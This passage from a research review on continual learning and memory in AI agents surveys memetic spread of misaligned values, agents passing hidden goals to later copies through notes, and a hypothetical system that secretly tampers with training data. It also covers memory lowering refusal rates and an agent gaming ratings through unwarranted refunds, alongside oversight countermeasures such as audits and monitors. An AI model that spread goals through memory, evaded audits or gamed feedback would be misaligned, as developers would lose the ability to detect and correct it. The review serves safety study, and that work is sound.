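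Several other researchers disagree with Subramani and colleagues about how likely such reflection is. The fifth post, *Perspectives on continual learning*, reports a survey of AI safety researchers. Eight of nine expected continually learning language-model agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in early transformative systems, meaning AI that could do most of the world's paid work. The respondents disagreed mainly about whether reflection would change an agent's goals. An agent can think about its values and decide to keep them. One respondent thought an agent with a single, unified goal would have less reason to reflect and end up with a different one.

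The survey was fairly low-effort, according to the post. Its definition of continual learning also seemed to require weight updates, as noted in two comments, so the answers may provide little evidence about memory.

### Values that spread through shared memory

If an agent's goals do change, the change may stay in one session or spread to others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) that values favoring long-term influence are the most likely to spread. An agent with such values has a reason to make later agents share them, unlike an agent that merely likes short function names.

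Mallen imagines an AI system that sometimes objects to how its company handles AI welfare. It usually takes only minor action, but occasionally it writes a note urging later copies to improve the situation. Over time, the concern grows strong enough that the system secretly tampers with the training data for future models.

A simple model makes the argument clearer. Let $q$ be the chance that a session without the note writes it, and $c$ the chance that a session with the note removes it. In the long run, the share of sessions that start with the note in memory is

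$$\frac{q}{q + c}$$

With invented values of $q = 0.001$ and $c = 0.01$, the share is about 9%. If the note promotes long-term influence, agents that already favor such influence will write it more often, and agents that come to agree with it may not report or remove it. If that raises $q$ to 0.01 and lowers $c$ to 0.001, the share is 91%. A value that was rare at release could become common this way, and an audit before release would probably miss it. Testers can fill a memory store with invented notes, but Mallen doubts that they can reproduce months of agents deciding which notes to keep.

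In 2025 Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. In a later post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he calls it the most plausible way for current AI systems to become consistently misaligned, but still thinks it quite unlikely, partly because the systems are so unreliable.

There have been some related incidents. The third post in the LessWrong series describes chatbot personas that persuade users to share "seed prompts", which let other people call up the same persona. These personas tend to value their own survival or replication, as one would expect from Mallen's argument, but they spread through people rather than a memory store. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned an internal software registry into a message board, and agents in separate runs read and built on the notes. The agents were looking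 for solutions to their assigned tasks, so this looks more like sharing methods than spreading a new goal.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether one agent can pass a misaligned goal to another through memory. They gave the first agent a misaligned character through its instructions and put it in a situation where it couldn't act on that character. A second agent, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, then inherited the first agent's memory. Some instructions described only the first agent's character and what it cared about, without telling it to pursue a misaligned goal or pass one on through memory. In 18% of runs with these instructions, the first agent still saved a misaligned goal and the second agent acted on it. When the instructions stated the goal outright, this happened in 58% of runs.

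In control runs, where both agents had ordinary instructions, neither ever pursued the goal. The experiment is good evidence that a goal can pass through memory to an agent that didn't start with it, but not that ordinary work produces such goals. Das and colleagues searched for instructions that would produce the effect and arranged the opportunity to act, and they don't claim to measure how often it would happen in practice. Two sessions are also too few to test Herd's idea of beliefs that develop over months.

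Of the ten goals the researchers followed, the three most harmful faded over 100 sessions of unrelated work, while the other seven survived. In one of the three cases, a later agent recognized the note as malicious and saved a warning against it, which corresponds to a higher $c$ in the formula.

Mallen's countermeasures rely mostly on the developer still having the original, better-behaved system. The developer can reset memory from time to time, split it into separate stores, repeat audits during deployment, or have a copy without memory monitor the one that has it. Each measure has a drawback. For example, resetting memory discards useful learning, and a copy without memory may lack the context to recognize a bad action. Mallen also recommends keeping memory in readable text, but an agent could copy a folder of notes about its character far more easily than it could steal its weights.

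### Agents that refuse less

Memory can make agents less safe even when nobody gives them a bad character. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through real software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed frozen. The researchers then asked the agent for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. It produced working harmful code for 0.6% of requests without the strategies and 20.6% with them. For the remaining 25% of requests, the agent with memory neither refused nor produced working harmful code.

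In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and the feedback they received, for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Seven models then handled a new request for which the action with the best past feedback was wrong. In one case, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had received good feedback told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made this kind of mistake in more than 60% of cases, while none of the seven made it without the histories.

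The researchers also let one customer-service agent build up its own history over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved well until about the sixtieth, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The test covered only one agent, with ten questions at each check, but it suggests that one memorable success can influence an agent more than a long, uneventful record.

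In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study of seven models, using only memories of harmless tasks. To test whether the longer context caused the results, they replaced the memories with ordinary instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web-browsing requests that agents carried out in this comparison, which covered five of the models.

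| | No memory | Memories of harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The effect therefore came from the content of the memories, not their length. In simulated household tasks, the same five models' rates rose by 2.6 to 8.9 percentage points. Retrieving more memories at once made agents less safe, and the effect persisted in runs of more than 800 steps. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less susceptible.

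Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories were records of how to get something done, and they made the agent more inclined to act. In some cases, memory had only corrected the format of the agent's commands, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. This explained 38.9% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household tasks. In these cases, memory had mainly improved the agent's capability, although the safety score got worse.

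Memory can also affect harmless work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored traits such as impatience or concern about cost in agents' memory, then gave the agents tasks to which those traits didn't apply. For example, an agent that remembers that a user likes cheap flights might choose too little storage for a backup. Across eight models, agents with the stored traits chose worse settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for agents with neutral memories. The researchers designed the scenarios as a stress test, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

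### A weaker refusal or a new goal

An agent that writes harmful code on request is dangerous, but it is still doing what its user wants. It has become less likely to refuse, and nothing in these results indicates that it has acquired a goal of its own. An agent with its own goal would probably act without being asked, try other methods when the first one failed, and sacrifice some success at its assigned task to pursue that goal.

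The agent that gave refunds comes closer to showing a changed goal, because it put good ratings ahead of the company's interests. It might have come to want high ratings, believed that the company wanted them, or just repeated what had worked before. An experimenter could offer the agent an easier way to raise its ratings. If it wanted high ratings, it should switch to the new method, but if it was repeating what had worked, it should keep giving refunds. To test whether it was acting on a belief about what the company wanted, the experimenter could tell it that the company no longer cares about ratings.

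The second agents in the experiment by Das and colleagues pursued a goal that their own users hadn't given them, but they often followed the inherited note rather mechanically. In about a third of the runs where circumstances didn't suit the goal, they tried to carry it out anyway.

Juggins avoided claiming that a new belief had changed the model's goals, because that would require a definition that separates goals from patterns of behavior. Subramani and colleagues call for experiments on realistic goal shifts, for example with models that have conflicting goals in different contexts. The distinction also affects which safeguards developers should use, because screening users' requests may be enough to protect against an agent that has become too compliant, but not against one that acts without being asked.

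### How memory can help with alignment

Memory also gives developers new ways to find and correct misaligned behavior. People and programs that monitor an agent can usually see its actions and sometimes its written reasoning. If its memory is readable, they can also see what it has kept from earlier sessions. A monitor could find the coding assistant's note about the purpose of the team's rules before the assistant broke a rule again. This depends on the agent writing down what really influences it, and the third post in the LessWrong series predicts that the faithfulness of memory will become its own research subject.

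The same post suggests that memory could improve models' reports about their own conduct. Some developers train models to confess to misbehavior after a task. But OpenAI's reasoning models lose access to their earlier reasoning once they have answered, and the software may have cut other parts of a long context, so a model may no longer have the information it needs to explain an action. A detailed record of past sessions would solve that problem, provided the model reports its contents honestly.

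Developers could also correct mistakes sooner. Respondents to the survey suggested storing marked examples of good and bad behavior, which a developer can do the day a problem appears. The experiments offer some support for this approach. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, agents carried out far fewer harmful requests than they did with memories of completing such tasks. But the agents completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often.

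Shao and colleagues tried telling agents to treat memories as references and to decide for themselves. This instruction is easy to add, but it recovered less than a third of the refusals that the coding agent had lost. The agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% originally. In the 40 short histories, the average rate of bad decisions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

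## Why developers want models that learn on the job

Developers keep adding memory to their agents despite these risks, because an agent without memory has to relearn its job every day. Some researchers want to go further and let experience change the model's weights.

### A worker who starts over

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the case for models that learn on the job after spending more than a hundred hours building tools for his show with language models. He had them clean up transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. He was more bothered that they stayed at five. When he threw out a model's bad paragraphs and showed it his own, it began to make good suggestions, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned about his taste. His human editors got better by noticing small things as they worked, without anyone designing a training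 program for them.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by passing notes from one student to the next. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never played, reads the notes and attempts a Charlie Parker tune. However good the notes get, no student will play well on the first try. Patel thinks many workplace skills are also hard to teach through notes alone. Even in programming, where people write most things down, he found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the session summary left out the reason for it.

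In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel adds the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains many such small tasks, so building a training process for each isn't worth the effort. A person can learn them from a few corrections.

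The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's first essay, agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought that models usually failed for other reasons. In 2025, they typically failed at long programming tasks because they got confused or were bad at acting independently. He guessed that simple fine-tuning would solve Patel's podcast problems. He also thought that reinforcement learning differed only in degree from the way people learn at work. Models needed more examples than people and were worse at judging whether they had done something well, but they were improving in both respects.

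### Sutton and Sutskever

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the Turing Award, has a more basic objection to frozen models. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that language models learn from examples of what people did, and never from the consequences of their own actions. In his view, a learner should change when its prediction fails, but a language model stays the same whatever happens. Patel objected that models often notice a mistake halfway through a math problem and start again. Sutton didn't accept that this involved a prediction about the world. The experiments on long sessions suggest that he overstates his case, because events during a session change a frozen model's behavior until someone clears the context.

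Sutton thinks learning can never stop because of what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents, so an agent has to rely on rough approximations. These have to suit the part of the world the agent is in, so when its situation changes, it has to learn again, however much training it had before release. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* pointed out that chat assistants already save memories about her, Sutton answered that "their weights never change."

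In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, programmer John Carmack's company, to start a lab for AI that learns in real time, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab wants to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable". But in a speech that month he conceded that nobody can build his proposed design yet, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away, according to Hu (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

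Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." If so, unfreezing the weights wouldn't be enough to make a model learn like an employee, because it might still need far more examples than one workplace can supply.

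### Notes, long contexts and frequent releases

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic, saying in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks. He has since suggested that longer context windows might be enough. Transformer reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026.

HunterJay (2026), in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, describes how this could work without any theoretical breakthrough. After each task, the agent writes short memories, which go into every later context, and detailed documentation, which stays on disk until the agent needs it. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens, a task takes up half of it, and the agent does ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens of memories. The space for memories then lasts

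$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

Around that time, the developer releases a better model, which takes over the notes and compresses them, perhaps making room for another 50 days. HunterJay made up these numbers and considers them pessimistic. If the agent added only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last more than a year.

In this scheme, the agent's knowledge of the company comes from its notes, and its general ability improves with each release. HunterJay suspects that memory features work poorly because writing a good note is hard. The model has to distinguish what it learned on the job from what every copy already knows, and guess how a fresh copy will interpret the note. Developers could train this skill by having one copy finish a task and write notes for a second copy, then rewarding their combined performance. Some of the second copy's tasks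 should be unrelated to the first copy's task, so that models also learn when to ignore a note. HunterJay hasn't tested the proposal.

The agent in this example processes about five million tokens a day and keeps 10,000 of them permanently in view, or one in 500. Whether that is enough depends on how much of an experience matters later. The research group Epoch AI estimates that if an agent records its work as screenshots, a million tokens cover at most half an hour, and eight months would take 10 billion tokens. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work.

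Developers can also add skills by training a new model. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that even if AI needs 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill, tens of thousands of copies can gather that data at once, and the next training run can use all of it. This wouldn't work for learning to win a war, because the copies can't each be sent into a different war. It also wouldn't help the biologist much, because the laboratory prepares its slides in its own way.

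### Whether a new science fits in a context window

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks much of this debate confuses information with knowledge. Notes can stop an agent from losing track of facts, but learning also produces new ways of thinking, which later learning builds on. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old replace an expert who has spent 20 years in a field. Byrnes doubts that a frozen model with a huge textbook on a completely unfamiliar science in its context could understand the science, criticize it and develop it further.

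Byrnes then imagines sealing a group of geniuses in a data center for the equivalent of a hundred years. He thinks human geniuses would come out with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models with frozen weights would not, however long their contexts.

Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate learners doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a program teaches itself a video game over a million rounds, changing its weights as it goes, and a language model trains on the record of those rounds. Once developers freeze the language model, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to run them.

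He accepts that a model can imitate someone who has spent a month learning introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. He also leaves open whether a system that repeatedly retrains a language model on its own discoveries could work. A frozen model that solves a hard problem in existing mathematics doesn't refute his claim, because its training covered that mathematics.

HunterJay's scheme also changes the weights, but only when a new model comes out, so the disagreement is mostly about how much an agent can learn between releases. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* argued that models can learn the rules of chess from their context but can't learn to play like the best humans that way. HunterJay replied that Claude can already play a made-up game after reading the rules and some examples, and that good notes about its mistakes would make the next copy play better.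 Neither offered an experiment, but one could have an agent with frozen weights play a new game thousands of times, keeping notes, and check whether it stops improving well below a retrained model's level.

Byrnes's argument matters more for research, including research on AI itself, than for most jobs, which don't involve founding a science. A customer-service agent mainly has to know the company's products and policies, and notes may be enough for that.

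### What companies have shipped

Much of what companies marketed as learning in 2026 changed stored text rather than the model's weights. For example, Anthropic (2026) gave a conference session on how memory and dreaming turn its agents into "self-learning systems". These agents do learn, but they save what they learn in files. The memory features in ChatGPT and Gemini also leave the weights unchanged.

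Cursor's Composer is an exception because Cursor retrains its weights on users' reactions. The startup Engram wants to do something similar for individual workplaces. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of Engram says that models are already very smart and that the bottleneck is now their understanding of new and changing contexts. She wants to put that understanding into the weights.

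In December 2025, Patel predicted that companies would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, that it would be real progress, and that human-level learning would take another 5 to 10 years. The first of these predictions has held up well. Douglas's forecast is harder to judge, because it depends on whether notes count as a satisfying solution. Patel doesn't think they do. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he still doubts that AI can do whole jobs as well as people if all it can do is write text files between sessions.

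The published gains from memory come largely from companies that sell it and from their customers. Anthropic published the result from Harvey, a customer whose agents completed six times as many tasks with dreaming. Agents can't complete more than 100% of their tasks, so Harvey's must have completed at most about 17% without dreaming. A company whose agents already complete 80% of their tasks could improve that rate by at most a quarter. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT compared its 2026 memory system with the 2025 one, so they don't show how much better memory is than no memory. Neither result measures how much money a customer saved.

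### What developers stand to gain

A programmer can currently start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code, so neither company can easily charge much more than the other. Patel expects continual learning to change this. If an agent has spent months learning how a company works, switching to a competitor's agent would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. Customers will try to avoid this dependence, but doing so may mean giving up an agent that keeps improving.

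Learning stored in notes makes a customer less dependent on the developer than learning stored in weights, because the customer can often copy the notes into a competitor's system. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer learning in the weights, even for jobs where notes would work equally well.

Patel also expects developers to compete for experience. They might give discounts to companies that allow training on their sessions, and withhold their best models from companies that refuse. In December 2025 he doubted that learning from use would give any developer a runaway lead, because competitors would copy the method and the millionth AI consultant would learn little that the others hadn't. By August 2026 he thought the advantage of being ahead would grow, since the best model would get the most complicated work and the most feedback. Both views could be partly right, because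 general skills may level off after enough experience while knowledge of a particular customer stays valuable and hard for a competitor to get.

### The cost of separate weights

Giving each customer a separate set of weights would be expensive because it prevents customers from sharing a computation. For every token a model writes, the chip has to read weights from its memory, and one reading can serve many requests at once. Let $R$ be the time needed to read the weights and $C$ the time needed to calculate one token for one request. If $B$ requests share the weights, the chip time per token is roughly

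$$\max\left(\frac{R}{B},\; C\right)$$

The cost per token falls as more requests share the weights, until the number of requests, $B$, reaches $R/C$. Patel estimates that this takes more than 2,400 requests for a model like DeepSeek V3. A large company with thousands of employees and agents could send enough requests to run its own version efficiently. An individual with personal weights might pay more than 100 times as much per token.

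Developers could share most of the weights among customers and give each customer a small add-on called an adapter. Patel's estimate applies only if adapters can't hold what an agent needs to learn. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* calculated that a chip could read 85 gigabytes of customer-specific data for every token, at a cost of about $10 per million tokens. That is affordable for valuable work, but the commenter knew of no method that would use the data to learn difficult new skills.

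A developer that customizes weights for each customer might also have to repeat the training for every customer when it releases a new model, because the customized weights are specific to the old one. The new model can usually still use notes written for the old one.

Continual learning also multiplies the testing a developer has to do. If a developer serves 1,000 companies, updates each one's weights every day and runs 3,000 trials on each new version, it runs three million trials a day, compared with 3,000 for a single frozen model at release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that regular audits during deployment would take a lot of resources, and that companies may just test models without simulating the conditions of real use. The series' authors are cautiously optimistic that such testing would be enough if the updates are text or sufficiently bounded.

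Many businesses also can't let a developer train on their internal work, as Herd pointed out in a comment on HunterJay's post. A developer could filter sensitive information first, but Herd expects this to work imperfectly. Keeping the information in notes avoids training on it. Liability is another deterrent, since a customer and a developer may disagree about who is responsible for what a model learned after the sale.

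### Knoche's overhang

Samuel Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) that models that learn by updating their weights could arrive sooner than most people expect. An overhang is unused potential that one missing component could release. Knoche says language models already have two kinds of superhuman memory. Their weights hold more facts and skills than a person could acquire in several lifetimes, and even a context window of 128,000 tokens holds a 300-page book. But nothing moves from the context into the weights. Knoche compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones. If researchers connected the two kinds of memory, models might improve abruptly, because everything else is already in place.

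His main evidence is Titans and Hope, two experimental designs from Google researchers in which parts of the network change while it reads. In one test, models had to learn two languages that have few written sources, first Manchu and then Kalamang. Models using ordinary in-context learning largely forgot Manchu when they learned Kalamang, while those with three levels of changing memory did nearly as well as when they had learned only one language.

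These were small experiments. The largest Hope model built from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters, and Knoche doesn't claim to know whether the approach will work in much bigger ones. A commenter on his post thinks the main obstacle is data, because the books and documents that models train on seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. Patel expects gradual progress, with a flawed early version well before anything that learns like a person.

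Knoche predicted that the first uses would be where a developer can compute an update separately and share it among many users, which describes Composer fairly well. If he is also right about a sudden improvement, developers would start using a new kind of learning just as their models became much more capable, and would have little time to replace safety methods designed for frozen weights.

### Inside companies first

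Knoche considers businesses the most interesting market for customized weights. A company could pay for a checkpoint that keeps training on its code, documents and internal messages. He notes that a senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year, so even an expensive system could be worth the price.

AI developers have particularly strong reasons to try models that learn on the job within their own companies. Their staff and agents generate enough requests to use one set of weights efficiently, they don't need a customer's permission to train on their own code, and better AI research is very valuable to them. A mistake would also affect fewer outsiders, at least at first. Subramani and colleagues hope that companies will not offer the general public agents with unbounded updates, in which case these agents would mainly be used internally.

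Competition could shorten the period when developers use a new model only internally. Patel notes that Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 but didn't release it until June. If models learned mainly from use, Anthropic would have missed a lot of experience with outside customers in those four months, and a competitor with a weaker model could have used the time to catch up.

A developer could reduce this conflict by letting one version learn internally and periodically releasing frozen checkpoints of it. Outside testers could then examine each checkpoint the public uses. The version that kept learning would stay inside the company, working on the company's code and perhaps on its next model, and outsiders could test it only if the company let them.

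## How a released model can keep training on experience

A released model can keep learning from experience in its weights only if its developer trains it on ordinary use. The developer derives a training signal from an interaction, uses it to change the weights slightly, and serves the changed model to the next user.

### From a conversation to new weights

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) breaks a logged interaction into the user's task $x$, the model's response $y$ and the user's next message $u$. In the naming-rule example, $x$ is the request for a function that reads orders from the database, $y$ is the code containing "getOrders", and $u$ is the complaint that the name should begin with "fetch".

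The developer then needs a loss $\ell$, a number that is high when the model's output is bad according to the training signal. One training step replaces the weights $W$ with

$$W' = W - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(W)$ measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Subtracting it moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. If the gradient for one weight is 3 and the learning rate is 0.01, that weight falls by 0.03.

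A user's complaint in plain English doesn't include a loss to train on, so *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) computes one from the model's own probabilities. The method shows the model the user's reply and records the probability it would now give each token of its earlier response. With invented numbers, the model might have given "fetch" a probability of 5% at first and 95% after reading the complaint. The loss measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, and training narrows that gap, so the model comes to favor "fetch" without seeing the complaint. Training this way on real conversations from the WildChat collection improved alignment and instruction-following on standard benchmarks without degrading other capabilities.

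Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar technique. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a list of the available tools at that point in the record. It then trains the model so that its probabilities without the list move toward those it gives with the list.

Deciding where a lesson applies is harder. The "fetch" rule is right for one team and wrong for most others. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* points out that one message can justify several changes that apply under different conditions, or no lasting change at all.

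### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills as a model learns new ones, happens because different skills depend on the same weights. Suppose a model had a single weight $w$, with a loss of $(w-1)^2$ on one task and $(w-3)^2$ on another. After training on the first task, $w$ is 1. Training on the second task alone then moves $w$ to 3, which raises the loss on the first task from 0 to 4. Training on both together would move $w$ to 2, with a loss of 1 on each. A real model has billions of weights, so some setting may well suit both tasks, but training on the new task alone is aimed only at reducing that task's loss.

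Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, a method called replay. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, argue that replay scales badly because the amount of old data to replay grows as a model is trained on more. Modern models have already been through many rounds of training, and what they learned in each would need protecting.

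Forgetting can be mild when training is carefully planned. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters improved an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, for legal, tax and journalistic work by training all its weights. The average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5. The developers report that they almost eliminated forgetting, although the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. They call their method continual learning, but it ended in a fixed release and they chose the data. A model that trains on whatever its users do gets a much less balanced mixture of data.

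### Training while reading

In test-time training, a model changes some of its weights while it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies the update formula to the text itself. The model predicts each token, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its weights about every 1,000 tokens to reduce its errors. It does the same with text it has written. The model can directly access only roughly the last 8,000 tokens, so it retains older text only in compressed form in its weights.

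In each block in the last quarter of the network, one feedforward layer changes and a second stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pre-training. The rest of the network doesn't change. During training, the researchers let the model update itself on each text and optimized its starting weights for how well it predicted the text as it updated.

With 3 billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted the text of books slightly better than an ordinary model that could look back at the whole context, and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was poor at recalling details. It retrieved a pass key hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary model. A system like this might learn the style of a codebase but forget specific details, such as a customer's account number.

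In test-time training, the model returns to its original weights before each new text. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a kind of in-context learning because what the model has learned disappears with the context.

### Models that write their own training data

Training directly on a document often teaches a model little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B questions about short passages without showing it the text. It answered 32.7% correctly before training on the passage and 33.5% after.

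In a method called SEAL, the model reads a passage, lists some of its implications, and then trains on both the passage and the list. To improve the lists, the researchers have the model write several, train a separate copy on each, and reinforce the kind of list whose copy best answers questions about the passage. After two rounds, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly higher than with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

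Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on visual puzzles, using a much smaller model that chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. After the outer loop had trained the model to make these choices, 72.5% of them led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

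SEAL stores each update in a low-rank adapter. It trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$ in place of the original weight matrix $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. A developer who keeps the adapter separate from $W$ can undo the update by removing the adapter.

Using SEAL on a live service would be difficult. Scoring one list takes 30 to 45 seconds, and every passage needs a set of questions with known answers, which a user's conversation doesn't provide. SEAL also doesn't solve forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined.

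### Changing a small part of the weights

Lin and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting by choosing which weights to change. They replaced one layer of a model with 1.3 billion parameters by a table of a million memory slots. The model looks up only a few slots for each token, so the researchers can find the ones that a new fact uses. They score slot $i$ by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

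where $c(i)$ is how often the model looks up the slot while reading the new fact, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $n(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. One that appears in only nine of them can score highly. The model trains the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

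After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, its score on NaturalQuestions, a set of unrelated questions, fell by 11%. Training all the weights of a comparable model cut the score by 89%, and training low-rank adapters cut it by 71%, but neither method taught more of the new facts.

The result for adapters shows that changing few weights isn't enough to prevent forgetting. An adapter is small, but the model adds it to matrices that every input passes through, whereas a memory slot affects only the inputs that look it up. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) extends the method to models pre-trained without a memory table. Forgetting was again minimal on factual tasks, while ordinary fine-tuning severely damaged mathematical reasoning.

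Both papers mainly tested whether models could learn facts, which a frozen model could look up in a memory store. Lin and colleagues want models to learn from mistakes in work such as programming, where retrieving the right note is harder, but they haven't yet shown that sparse updates make this possible.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues start from the observation that an ordinary language model has only two speeds. Attention responds to every new token, and the feedforward layers never change after training. Their design, Hope, has feedforward blocks that update at different intervals. If block $\ell$ updates every $C_\ell$ tokens, its weights $\theta_\ell$ follow the rule

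$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \eta_\ell \sum_{\text{last } C_\ell \text{ tokens}} \nabla \ell(\theta_\ell) \quad \text{every } C_\ell \text{ tokens}$$

and stay fixed in between. For example, one block might update every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. When new material overwrites something in the fast block, the slow one may still hold it, and the fast block can sometimes recover it from there.

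The researchers converted existing Llama 3 models to this design and gave them classification tasks in which new categories kept arriving. One task had 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant. The converted models did better on all three datasets than the same models using ordinary in-context learning, and better than two established continual learning methods. This fits the earlier finding that Hope could learn two rare languages in turn without losing the first.

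Hope models built from scratch had the same weakness as test-time training. They did better than ordinary transformers on tests of language and common sense, but found a long identifier hidden in 16,000 tokens only 24.8% of the time, compared with 40.8% for a transformer. A variant that kept ordinary attention scored 42.4%.

The four approaches also differ in who gets a change and how a developer could remove it.

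| | Shared with other users | Limited in advance | Removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test-time training** (Tandon and colleagues) | No, each text has its own temporary weights | Only certain layers can change | Yes, by discarding the temporary weights |
| **SEAL** (Zweiger and colleagues) | Only if the developer serves the updated model to them | The adapter's size is fixed | Yes, while the adapter is separate |
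| **Sparse memory** (Lin and colleagues) | Yes, if their requests look up the changed slots | 500 slots per update | Yes, by restoring the slots' old values, unless later updates have changed them too |
| **Hope** (Behrouz and colleagues) | Depends on whether users share the slower blocks | The timing of updates is fixed | Fast blocks can reset after each context; slow ones need a saved copy |

None of the limits in the third column restricts how much the model's behavior may change, and neither does a cap on the length of a note. Changes can also accumulate, so a thousand updates of 500 slots each could alter up to half of the million slots. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) goes further and presents a method that provably keeps training from altering the released file, but whether a limit on weights can guarantee anything about behavior is a separate problem.

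### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's live training of Composer, which adjusts all the weights for all users, is less restrained than any of these methods.

Live training supplements a much larger amount of conventional training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. It trained the model further on code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Simulating the programmer's computer works well, but Jackson and colleagues consider the programmer much harder to simulate. Live training, which Cursor described in March 2026, uses the reactions of real programmers instead.

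The cycle begins with software in the editor that records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor turns those responses into a reward $r_i$ for each output $y_i$. It hasn't published the exact formula for the live updates, but a standard one of this kind is

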